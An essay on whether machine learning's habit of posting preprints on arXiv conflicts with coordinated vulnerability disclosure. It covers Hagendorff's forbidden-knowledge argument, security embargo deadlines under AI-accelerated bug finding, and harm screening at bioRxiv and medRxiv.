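# Preprint servers and responsible disclosure in machine learning: when there are no patches to apply

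## The argument and the terms it uses

Responsible disclosure, more recently called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is the usual way of handling dangerous findings in computer security. Someone who discovers a flaw in a product privately tells the people who can fix it, then publishes once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. By contrast, researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, usually post their papers as soon as they have written them. They use preprint servers, websites such as arXiv that host papers after a light check instead of peer review. Thilo Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, argued that these practices conflict, and that for some findings researchers should either not do the work or not publish it.

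### A question for number theorists

His main example comes from pure mathematics. In *The Importance of Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo and Clifton (2019) imagine a number theorist who has found a fast way to factorise large numbers, which means finding the primes that multiply to give them. Should this person publish? If so, when, where and how? If not, what should they do instead, and should they have thought about it before they started?

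The question matters because of RSA, a widely used encryption method. RSA relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two large primes p and q almost instantly, but no publicly known method can recover them from their product N in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer once N has many hundreds of digits. The owner of a key publishes N and a number e, and keeps a number d secret, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To encrypt a message, written as a number m, the sender raises m to the power e and keeps the remainder on division by N. To recover m, the owner raises the result to the power d and again keeps the remainder on division by N.

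If p = 3 and q = 11, then N = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. The exponents e = 3 and d = 7 work because 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than 20. Encrypting the message 4 means cubing it to get 64 and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. Decrypting means raising 31 to the seventh power and taking the remainder again, which gives 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the 20, then the 7, and decrypt every message. "Fast" here means that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits, so longer keys would add little protection.

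*Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, Müller and Shah, 2023) includes a later student exercise on the same question. It lists some of what depends on RSA: encrypted web pages, encrypted email, and the digital signatures that computers use to check that a software update is genuine. Software makers send out repairs as signed updates, so a break of RSA would damage the usual means of delivering a repair.

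Chiodo and Clifton put their question to many mathematicians. A typical reply was "I would publish it on arXiv immediately", with the claim that mathematicians have a right to publish whatever mathematics they do. When pressed on the consequences, which Chiodo and Clifton say include the collapse of internet commerce, one respondent blamed the people who use RSA. This evidence is anecdotal. Chiodo and Clifton give no numbers, and they say that many mathematicians, but not all, answer this way. Hagendorff repeats the reply as typical but omits that qualification.

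This attitude does exist. In *Who owns the theorem?* (2020), a mathematician describes uploading each paper to arXiv as soon as it is finished, before sending it to a journal, and asks whether one may choose not to publish a theorem, or whether anyone may forbid it. Something close to the imagined case happened in March 2021, when Claus Peter Schnorr, a senior cryptographer, submitted a paper to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a preprint server for cryptography. The abstract described a factoring method that would "destroy the RSA cryptosystem". According to the podcast episode *Schnorr, Factoring and Lattices!* (Cryptography FM, 2021), he posted a revised version two days later, and some cryptographers doubted the method. The security writer Bruce Schneier rejected the claim in *No, RSA Is Not Broken* (2021). The server's light check had let the paper through, and the only reason no disaster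 followed was that the method did not work as described.

Rumours of a fast factoring algorithm returned in late November 2026, this time about AI companies. The paper that Anthropic then released did not concern RSA, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). On November 25, Google had posted an AI-written paper claiming to improve on a 1992 guarantee about factoring time, but it showed no practical break of RSA, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026).

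Chiodo now applies the point to AI as well as number theory. In his Cambridge course notes, *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), he suggests that mathematicians who do nothing harmful with a result themselves must still consider who they are giving it to.

### From the reply to the conclusion

Hagendorff gets from the mathematicians' reply to his own conclusion in three sentences. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

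1. Responsible disclosure means delaying the publication of a vulnerability until a patch or some other precaution is in place.
2. Preprint servers let authors skip the delay.
3. Some knowledge in machine learning has no patch.
4. So researchers should refrain from conducting some research, or from publishing it.

The original wording is more cautious in its premises than in its conclusion. Preprint servers "can be" an impediment, and there "might be" no patches for "certain types" of knowledge, but the conclusion is an ethical requirement, though only in "certain areas".

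It is not obvious what premise 2 contributes. If a finding has no patch, then waiting for one achieves nothing, whether the paper is bound for arXiv or for a journal. What preprint servers change is who makes the decision. Hagendorff sketches three routes to publication: immediate release as a preprint, ordinary peer review, and an assessment of risks beforehand, which may end in full publication, publication in stages, distribution to selected people, or no publication at all. Journal editors could take part in that assessment. An author who posts a preprint goes round them, so whatever restraint there is has to come from the author. (He notes the same gap for research inside companies, which often has no academic publication process to begin with.)

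Premises 1 and 3 also do not match. In premise 1, he defines responsible disclosure as disclosure that waits for patches "or other precautionary measures", but premise 3, about machine learning, mentions only patches. A finding with no patch might still allow precautions, such as warning the people at risk. The ordinary advice to delay would then apply, and nobody would need to give up the research. The conclusion follows only if premise 3 also means that no useful precaution exists, which is much harder to show.

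The factoring example illustrates authors skipping a delay before publication, not knowledge with no patch, and it does not come from machine learning. RSA has a remedy of sorts, since its users can move to other encryption methods. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's discoverer could hurry them along by solving a few public factoring challenges, which would prove that the algorithm exists without revealing it. Because the move would be slow and expensive, there is reason to delay publication, perhaps for years, but not obviously reason to withhold it forever.

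The passage also leaves out premises that the conclusion needs: that somebody would misuse the knowledge, that they would not soon get it another way, and that the harm would exceed the good. Hagendorff states the first elsewhere, treating it as fundamental that there will always be people with malign motives who exploit whatever is technically possible.

### Preprint, patch, embargo, dual use

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. Schnorr's paper and Hagendorff's own 2019 text were both preprints. Many machine learning researchers value preprints for fairness as well as speed. Mishkin, Tabb and Matas (2020) argue that early posting helps junior researchers build a reputation and protects them against the theft of their ideas, and they see no reason why anyone but the authors should decide whether to post. The drawbacks they mention in their abstract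 do not include danger to outsiders.

A patch is a change that removes a flaw and that the maker can send cheaply to everyone affected. For example, a browser company issues a patch when it corrects a faulty line of code and every copy of the browser downloads the correction overnight. A repair that requires every owner to buy a new device is a remedy but not a patch, because the maker cannot send it cheaply to everyone affected.

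An embargo is the agreed period in which only the people preparing the fix know about the finding. For example, the discoverer of the browser flaw might agree to keep quiet while the company writes and tests its fix.

Dual use means that the same thing can serve beneficial and harmful ends. One of Hagendorff's examples is research showing that Facebook posts can predict depression. A health service could use these predictions to offer help early, and an employer or insurer could use them to turn people away. The researchers' intentions do little to determine how a method is used, because later users may not share them.

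### Forbidden knowledge and information hazards

Hagendorff takes the term "forbidden knowledge" from sociology and broadens it. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, use it for knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. Hagendorff writes "produced or shared", which extends the term to publication, so a result can count as forbidden even when nobody objects to the experiment behind it.

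Knowledge can be forbidden because of how researchers obtain it or because of what happens once people have it. *The production of forbidden knowledge* (2015) calls the first type methodological and the second consequentialist. Data from an experiment on people who never consented are methodologically forbidden, however harmless the findings. A 2002 paper describing the synthesis of poliovirus belongs to the consequentialist type because the laboratory work broke no rule about the treatment of subjects, but people worried that terrorists might copy it. Hagendorff also mentions knowledge forbidden by its nature, which he regards as mostly a religious matter, and then discusses only consequences. Only consequences matter for the argument about patches, since no patch or delay could make an unethical experiment acceptable.

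Working scientists object far more to unethical methods than to socially unwelcome results. Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 academic researchers in 2002 and 2003. Of these, 36 agreed that a journal editor should reject a paper if the reviewers conclude that its data came from unethical methods. Only two agreed that an editor should reject a paper because its results would undermine or clash with societal norms, and 37 disagreed. Hagendorff cites this as a sign that most researchers would oppose rejection on grounds of social acceptability. That is a fair reading, but the finding is weak evidence about dangerous papers. The interviewers' statement did not mention misuse, and a working method for breaking encryption does not clash with a norm in the way that an unwelcome finding about intelligence might. The group was divided on the general principle. 28 agreed that scientists must seek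 out and report the truth regardless of its ethical, legal or social implications, and 23 agreed that society has the right to limit what scientists study and how, so at least ten agreed with both.

An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), which distinguishes several ways the harm can arise. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be hazardous too, because a capable team that knows a fission bomb is possible may be able to work out the details. Drawing attention to something already published can also raise the risk, because an adversary has many options and does not know which are worth pursuing. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can have the same effect, because the adversary can infer from them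 that the information is valuable.

Hagendorff calls forbidden knowledge "akin" to an information hazard, but the terms do different work. To call something an information hazard is to say that spreading it carries a risk. Bostrom expressly declines to set the harms he lists against the benefits of information, and says that policy would have to wait for that comparison. To call something forbidden knowledge is to say that people should not produce it or share it, so the comparison has already been made, or skipped. The fast factoring algorithm would certainly be an information hazard. Whether it should also be forbidden knowledge is what the argument has to establish. (A mistaken proof that RSA is broken would be neither, on these definitions, though it could still start a panic.)

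### Giving up the research, or only the publication

The 2019 text does not settle how much researchers should give up. Its key sentence requires them to "refrain from conducting research or publishing it in certain areas", but its conclusion says that forbidden knowledge should limit only how researchers share their findings, not their pursuit of legitimate research questions.

Read strictly, the two passages are compatible. Someone who does the research but keeps it private has met a requirement to refrain from either doing it or sharing it. The word "legitimate" also allows that some questions are illegitimate, although Hagendorff never says which. But other passages point towards giving up the research itself. He sees promise in combining abstaining from specific research, restricting the spread of knowledge and educating people about risks. He also rejects any restriction on foundational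 research, because machine learning has such general uses. At most he accepts restricting narrow strands of applied work, such as synthetic media (computer-generated images, video, sound and text), and he thinks even that is problematic because it undermines scientific freedom.

The conclusion has a strong version, in which researchers leave certain applied questions alone, and a weak version, in which they may investigate those questions but should withhold some or all of what they find. The weak version fits more of the text and is consistent with the view of Chiodo and colleagues, who tell students that "publish" and "don't publish" are not the only options.

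The journal version, published in 2020, does not resolve the problem. It repeats word for word the sentence about refraining and the statement that limits should fall on sharing. Most of the changes elsewhere soften the case. The abstract now gives the aim as outlining "deliberations" rather than "norms", though the introduction keeps the old wording. The journal version also concedes that the mere possibility of someone doing harm cannot be the main reason for restricting knowledge excessively. It drops a passage supposing that much harm, including election rigging, could have been avoided if the scientists behind psychological targeting had not published their work or not done it. It also takes up an objection that the preprint had not considered, that a survey of misusable applications ought to follow its own advice and stay unpublished. It replies that the weak harm of offering loose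 inspiration does not outweigh the value of starting the discussion. That reply is sensible, but it compares harm with benefit, which the argument from missing patches never does.

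## How computer security discloses vulnerabilities

Hagendorff describes responsible disclosure only as a delay before publication, but the delay is part of a longer procedure. The people responsible for the software also have to confirm the flaw, then write and release a fix. Users then have to install it, ideally before an attacker reaches them. This procedure worked well, for example, for a flaw in Google's Pixel 10 phone.

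### A flaw in a phone, from report to repair

Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used products for unknown flaws, found this one while adapting an attack it had built for the Pixel 9. On the newer phone, the driver for the video-processing chip (the program that controls the chip) let ordinary software write directly to the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker could combine this with an earlier flaw in an audio decoder to take over the phone remotely without its owner touching anything, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in May.

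Project Zero told the Android team about a flaw in November 2025. Each Project Zero report contains a detailed technical description and a deadline for publication, according to its FAQ (Project Zero, 2019). The vendor (the company or volunteer project responsible for the product) then has to confirm that the flaw is real. If the vendor says it will not issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug, which needs no secrecy. Someone who finds a flaw and wants help can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University in the US. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, contact the vendor and start planning publication.

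The Android team released a patch in February 2026, 71 days after the report and within the 90-day limit. Project Zero's rule at the time allowed the details to be published 30 days after the patch, and the exploit (a working method of attack) was public by May. Publishing the details after a patch lets defenders check that the fix works, since first attempts sometimes fail, and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

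Installing the fix is the last step and often the slowest. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, notes that a vulnerability is fixed for users only once they download and install the update. The delay between release and installation is called the "patch gap". There is often an earlier delay too, since a chip company may have finished a fix that phone makers have not yet built into their own updates. To alert those phone makers, Project Zero now announces within about a week of reporting a flaw that it has done so, without giving technical details. For example, its *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

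The Pixel flaw was an easy case, since Google employed the finders, developed the operating system and sold the phone.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

There are two simpler alternatives to this policy. Under non-disclosure, the finder tells only the vendor and keeps the vulnerability secret for as long as the vendor wants. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, so that users can protect themselves and the vendor has a strong reason to fix the vulnerability quickly.

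CERT/CC took a position between them in October 2000. It announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers shared flaws, that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller, a critic quoted in Government Technology, said that withholding information for 45 days because there was no fix helped attackers, who did not need that long. He also thought that CERT/CC would face blame whatever it did.

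CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends disclosure on the grounds that secrecy was never a stable alternative. People who find vulnerabilities and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act, and they often publish working exploits when they do.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when details of a flaw could come out. Many fixes took over six months, and some reports never led to a fix. Project Zero then introduced deadlines. Of the 2,131 flaws it had recorded under the 90-day deadline by July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% in time, and Project Zero had published the other 95 without a patch. This comparison has no control group, and vendors may have been speeding up anyway. But one vendor's response time improved by 40% across seven years of reports on the same product, which is consistent with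 Project Zero's explanation that deadlines sped up fixes. The deadlines also led some vendors to put Project Zero's reports ahead of others that had no deadline.

Project Zero argued that disclosing those 95 unpatched flaws put users of the affected software in little extra danger. It usually published one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could probably have found a substitute for that link. This argument was reasonable when turning a report into an attack took scarce expertise, but it is weaker now that AI can do much of that work.

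The law professor Peter Swire gave a more general account in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He began with two seemingly contradictory slogans, the computer experts' "there is no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships." He argued that each can be right in its own setting, because disclosure helps security when it helps defenders a great deal and attackers only a little. Concealment works best against a first attack. With mass-market software, attackers can easily try the same product many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, so a hidden weakness does not stay hidden for long. Many defenders, in turn, can learn from publication what to repair.

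Swire's model is mainly about whether to disclose a flaw. An embargo changes who benefits from disclosure by delaying it. The details of a flaw mostly help attackers before a patch exists and mostly help defenders once users have installed the patch.

### The deadlines now

CERT/CC still publishes vulnerabilities after 45 days. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires changes to a technical standard or to core parts of an operating system. It considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help.

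Google's Project Zero changed its disclosure rule on November 13, 2026. Previously, a vendor had 90 days to produce a patch, and if it met that deadline, the details stayed private for another 30 days while users installed the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, called this timeline "clearly insufficient" now that AI helps people find and exploit flaws. Project Zero now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, even if the vendor hasn't fixed it, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028.

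The first stage of Project Zero's new rule is stricter only for vendors that patch slowly. The old text, *90+30 policy*, gives the example of a flaw patched on day 47, whose details were published on day 77. Under the new rule, they would be published on day 90, unless the vendor asked for earlier publication or the details were already public. For a flaw patched on day 83, publication moves from day 113 to day 90.

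Project Zero phased the change in because vendors objected to a sudden switch. They feared that it would give attackers a supply of unfixed flaws, and that vendors who could not meet the deadline would stop trying. Project Zero may still allow more time for hardware flaws on rare occasions. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which are flaws in the design of processors.

### When the delay is worth its cost

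During an embargo, users remain exposed to anyone who already knows about the flaw, and they cannot take precautions because nobody has told them. The delay is worthwhile only if it leads to enough protection to outweigh that exposure. This depends on five conditions, which follow from the steps between reporting a flaw and protecting users.

1. Someone identifiable can fix the flaw. Otherwise the finder has nobody to tell, and a private report starts no work.
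2. A fix exists, or will exist by the end of the embargo. If not, publication does the same damage later.
3. The fix spreads cheaply. A repair that has to reach each user by hand may take longer than any embargo could last.
4. Users install it. Publication is dangerous for those who have not.
5. Attackers are unlikely to find the flaw during the embargo. If they do find it, the secrecy keeps only the defenders uninformed.

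Google's Chrome browser almost fully meets the third and fourth conditions. Google releases security updates weekly and is testing two a week (The Hacker News, *Three Recent Chrome Releases Fix 1,442 Flaws*, 2026). It is also working on ways to apply them without restarting the browser. Other software is much slower to update. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) described colleagues whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running data centres, while smaller programs on their workstations update themselves. Bagnall suggested that projects this different might not need the same security process.

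The conditions can be partly met, and a fix need not be a patch. Some vendors have begun to protect users by temporarily switching off the affected part of a program. Flaws in AI models themselves often meet the second condition only in part. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches tend to fix these flaws incompletely and at considerable cost.

The fifth matters a lot, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that on each day of an embargo, some attacker independently finds the flaw with probability p. The chance that the flaw stays hidden for n days is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the flaw has about a 91% chance of staying hidden through a 90-day embargo. If p is 1%, that chance falls to about 40%, and shortening the embargo to 30 days raises it to about 74%. These values of p are invented, and the real value would vary from flaw to flaw. Nobody has measured it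 well, because attackers do not announce what they have found.

### Flaws that someone else's AI can find

Maintainers of open-source software were arguing about the fifth condition months before Project Zero changed its policy. On April 28, 2026, Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer who also coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote to oss-security about a "deluge" of reports from people using large language models (LLMs) to search code for flaws. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially discover any flaw found this way, and to give up on embargoes for them. He worried partly that companies train their models on users' conversations, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot for help with a secret flaw might expose it to other users.

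Greg Dahlman replied that training takes far longer than the list's 14-day limit on embargoes. He also objected to treating all AI-found flaws alike, whether someone found them by feeding the code to a small model on a desktop computer or Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars finding them. He argued that dropping the embargo would not reduce the work, because the cost of finding flaws was falling faster than the cost of fixing them, and every public emergency interrupts the people doing the fixing.

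Willy Tarreau, by contrast, argued against embargoes. He was already handling more and more such flaws without one, merging and releasing fixes quickly while leaving unneeded details out of the public notes. "Embargoes now play against security", he wrote, because users stay exposed until someone acts. He thought the strength of the model hardly mattered, because a determined person could eventually get the same result by running a small one several times.

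The main dispute is about how much it costs to find the flaw again, more than whether AI found it first. Stanley passed on a colleague's version of Dahlman's objection, which is that public models are slow and expensive, so saying someone else could find the same flaw is like saying that enough time and money will find anything. That seems right when searches are expensive, but it is a poor defence of a long embargo if the price keeps falling during it.

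Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, said that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in May that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. These finders were honest, but Jacob Bachmeyer pointed out that the next person to run the same tool might not be, in which case the first sign of a second discovery would be an attack. He suggested treating duplicate reports as a reason to end the embargo and fix the flaw faster. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, went further in May and said that he regarded any bug reported with AI as public by definition.

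Bachmeyer was answering a correspondent who called publication absurd because it helps attackers and takes away maintainers' control over their schedule. The objection has some merit when only a few people could have found the flaw. Bagnall gave a better reason to keep some coordination: LLMs also make it easier to build an attack from a patch, so it matters more than before that everyone affected can patch at the same time.

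In a follow-up message, Stanley said that his projects already capped embargoes at 90 days, and that the number of private reports was causing accidents that ended embargoes early. Making reports public immediately would let more of the community help. His rule for the time being was to avoid embargoes unless necessary and to be careful about using public AI services on embargoed flaws.

Later cases mostly support the worry. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a security analyst, Himanshu Anand, who reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, a researcher had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. According to Google's *Expanding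 Transparency*, the company receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, though it is hard to tell how much the odds of a duplicate have risen without the total number of reports.

Embargoes also fail when details leak. The security firm Calif had two embargoes broken by leaks in successive months, covering flaws in the programming languages PHP and Java. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in November that the languages' developers had to rush out the fixes.

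The best evidence against the view that embargoes have become useless comes from attack counts. Google's threat analysts found that monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August 2026, reaching 10,740. Attacks on flaws with no fix yet available rose much less, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month over those eight months, as ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reported. The rise would probably have been steeper if criminals were routinely rediscovering embargoed flaws. However, the count includes only detected attacks and stops in August. It is weaker evidence about how long embargoes can safely last.

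### The queue for patches

AI has also made the second condition harder to meet, because people have to check and repair what the models find. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and keeps a public tally. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted a total of 1,596 flaws disclosed to maintainers. By November 2 the total was 5,087, across 680 projects, and Anthropic (2026) knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight.

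The other 4,458 are not all dangerous flaws awaiting repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without a check by an outside firm and warns that they may include false positives. Outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The security company VulnCheck doubted an earlier version of the figure because Anthropic's records contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Patches also take time, so the most recent reports would be unfixed under any system.

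An earlier queue, of flaws waiting to be reported, may be more worrying. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet had the capacity to report. No disclosure deadline has started for these flaws, and the search has not led any maintainer to work on them. In practice this is non-disclosure, although nobody chose it as a policy. More broadly, organisations given early access to Anthropic's strongest models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

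Anthropic has responded by shortening its deadlines. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, it will aim to publish after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, instead of after 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old window was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same bug, and that the company now sees rediscovery more often. The limit remains seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, and the company tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other organisations' software,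 explicitly including those found by AI.

Disclosure deadlines can be hard to keep. When Anthropic shortened its window, it still hadn't published some serious flaws that were already past the existing 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Some maintainers may also be unable to keep up with the new pace. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, said of Project Zero's change that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

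Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about when to publish full technical details of a flaw once a patch is out. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days, to give users time to install the patch. Project Zero has abolished the same wait, because attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately and the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anand's experience supports Project Zero's view. With a language model's help, he turned a published patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in half an hour. But he is an experienced analyst. Less skilled attackers may not manage this even with AI, so withholding the details for a month may still protect some people who have not yet updated.

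## Preprint servers and the habit of posting at once

A disclosure deadline works only if somebody controls the date of publication. On arXiv, the author does, and can usually make a finding public within a day or two of finishing the paper.

### How a paper gets onto arXiv

To post in a section of arXiv for the first time, an author needs an endorsement from someone established there. Until January 21, 2026, an email address at a university or other research institution was enough. arXiv changed the rule to keep out fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Endorsers check that a paper suits the subject area but do not have to read it closely or confirm that it is correct.

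Volunteer moderators who are experts in the field then check that the submission is in the right category, contains original research of interest to the field, and reads like a scholarly paper. They do not referee it as a journal would. They can put it on hold if they need more time. According to arXiv's help page *Why is my submission on Hold?*, most holds end within 48 hours.

A paper submitted to arXiv by 2 pm Eastern time on a Tuesday normally appears at 8 pm the same day and is emailed to subscribers overnight. According to the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, arXiv makes no announcements on Fridays or Saturdays, so a paper submitted on Friday evening comes out on Monday. Between 2015 and 2026, the median machine learning paper appeared one working day after submission, and nine in ten appeared within two. Some categories are slower, and in Computers and Society a tenth of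 papers took at least 21 working days. IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in October 2026 that a few authors' low-quality submissions were delaying good papers by days or weeks.

An author can delete or delay a submission until arXiv announces it, but cannot take it back afterwards. A withdrawal adds a new version that gives the reason and omits the paper's text, but anyone can still download the earlier versions in full, as *Withdrawing an article* explains. arXiv considers requests for complete removal only when the submitter had no legal right to license the paper.

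This makes withdrawal a poor and possibly harmful remedy for a dangerous paper. From a notice saying that a paper was withdrawn because criminals could use its method, readers would learn which earlier version to download. The notice would also be easy to find, since Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) have compiled a dataset of more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers with the comments explaining each withdrawal.

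### Whether arXiv can refuse a dangerous paper

arXiv can refuse a dangerous paper, but it has no published rule telling moderators to look for danger. Its moderation policy gives examples of reasons for declining a paper, including plagiarism, lack of originality, careless preparation and images likely to cause egregious offence. Danger to the public is not among them, but the policy states that the list is not exhaustive and that arXiv may decline or remove any content. A moderator could therefore put an alarming paper on hold, but would first have to notice the problem and decide, without written criteria, that it was serious enough.

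arXiv's recent change of status has not altered this. On July 1, 2026, it left Cornell University and became an independent nonprofit. Its leaders had said that they did not plan to change its central mission, as Physics Today (2026) reported in May, and arXiv told users that submitting and reading papers would stay the same. The Next Web expected the move to give arXiv more autonomy over moderation. That would make a rule on dangerous papers easier to adopt, but arXiv has used its rule-making so far to deal with the volume and quality of submissions.

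*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new submissions a month. CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked output from a large language model, such as references to papers that do not exist.

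arXiv now takes computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, The Decoder reported. It could in principle also require peer review first for papers that describe, say, working attacks on systems in use. But while a moderator can identify a review article from its first page, they may need to know a lot about a system to see that a paper endangers its users.

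Any such check would also fall to volunteers who are already short of time. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the new limit, complains that moderators' capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month. A danger check that needed expert judgement would reduce that capacity, unless arXiv applied it to very few papers.

### Why machine learning researchers post at once

Machine learning took to preprints earlier than most of computer science. Sutton and Gong (2017), in *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science*, matched published papers against arXiv and found copies of over 60% of those in machine learning. Across the most selective computer science conferences, the figure was 23% for 2017, up from 1% a decade earlier. Of the 2017 papers with a copy on arXiv, authors had posted 56% before or during peer review. These shares are probably higher now. Submissions to arXiv's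 AI category have grown more than sixfold in the past two years.

One reason to post is priority, or recognition as the first to find something. arXiv records when an author submits each paper and keeps every public version, which helps to settle who had a result first, as *Submission Version Availability* points out. Publishing through a conference takes months. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, usually takes submissions in May, announces its decisions in September and meets in December. Several groups may be working on the same idea, so an author who waits for the decision gives the others four months to publish it first.

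Papers posted early also tend to get more citations. Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018), in *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, compared papers accepted by leading computer science conferences. Those posted to arXiv before acceptance received on average 65% more citations in the following year than those posted afterwards, after adjustment for the authors' standing, the conference and time on arXiv. The researchers say that this does not show cause and effect. Authors may, for example, be quicker to post the papers they are proudest of. But the comparison gives authors some grounds to believe that waiting would mean fewer citations, and that belief alone could lead them to post early.

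These incentives put a group at a disadvantage if it waits to post while others do not. Suppose two groups find the same attack on a widely used AI system, and both would prefer that its developer hear about it first. If one group waits and the other posts, the group that posted gets the credit, and the other group's delay does not protect users. Each group therefore has a reason to post, even though both would prefer that neither did. A rule that applied to everyone could remove the disadvantage.

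The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, used to restrict early posting to keep reviewers from learning who had written a paper. Until early 2024, it barred authors from posting a preprint between one month before a submission deadline and the decision on the paper. Authors could avoid the restriction by posting earlier. The objections that Mishkin and colleagues raised on behalf of junior researchers would also apply to a rule against posting dangerous work early, though such a rule would affect far fewer papers.

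### Servers that screen for harm

bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, asks about harm directly. According to bioRxiv (2022), its staff first check that a submission is complete, within scope and free of identifying details such as photographs of patients, and software looks for plagiarism. A working scientist then considers two questions: whether the paper presents biological research, and whether posting it as a preprint could harm the public. If there is a concern, the staff discuss it and can bring in the server's founders or outside advisers. They may send the paper back to its authors to fix the problem, or decline it as better published after peer review.

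bioRxiv turns away about 5% of submissions on all grounds together, so the share it refuses as harmful must be smaller. The process usually takes 24 to 48 hours. That is about as long as a machine learning paper takes to appear on arXiv, which suggests that asking about harm need not slow down the great majority of papers.

However, "harm" here covers two things. bioRxiv's own account gives the example of a paper that disputes the link between tobacco and cancer, which would hurt people by misleading them. Hagendorff is concerned with accurate findings that help someone do damage. medRxiv, the sister server for health research, screens for both. Its screening list includes both studies that could undermine accepted advice on infectious disease and "dual-use research of concern", biologists' term for research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. It accepts papers only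 in English, because its staff cannot screen for dangerous content in other languages.

Otherwise the procedure is similar. Clinicians and health professionals judge whether a paper could harm the public, and the process usually takes two to four days, according to medRxiv (2022). medRxiv used to decline work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but it relaxed this rule for the virus behind covid-19, which many laboratories were already studying, according to BMJ's *Pandemic preprints* (2021). Refusing those papers would have kept useful results from the people fighting the disease.

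bioRxiv and medRxiv are nearly as strict as arXiv about keeping papers once they are posted. bioRxiv removes them only in extraordinary circumstances, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023). medRxiv says it has removed papers for legal or safety reasons in extremely rare cases. Screening therefore has to provide almost all the protection.

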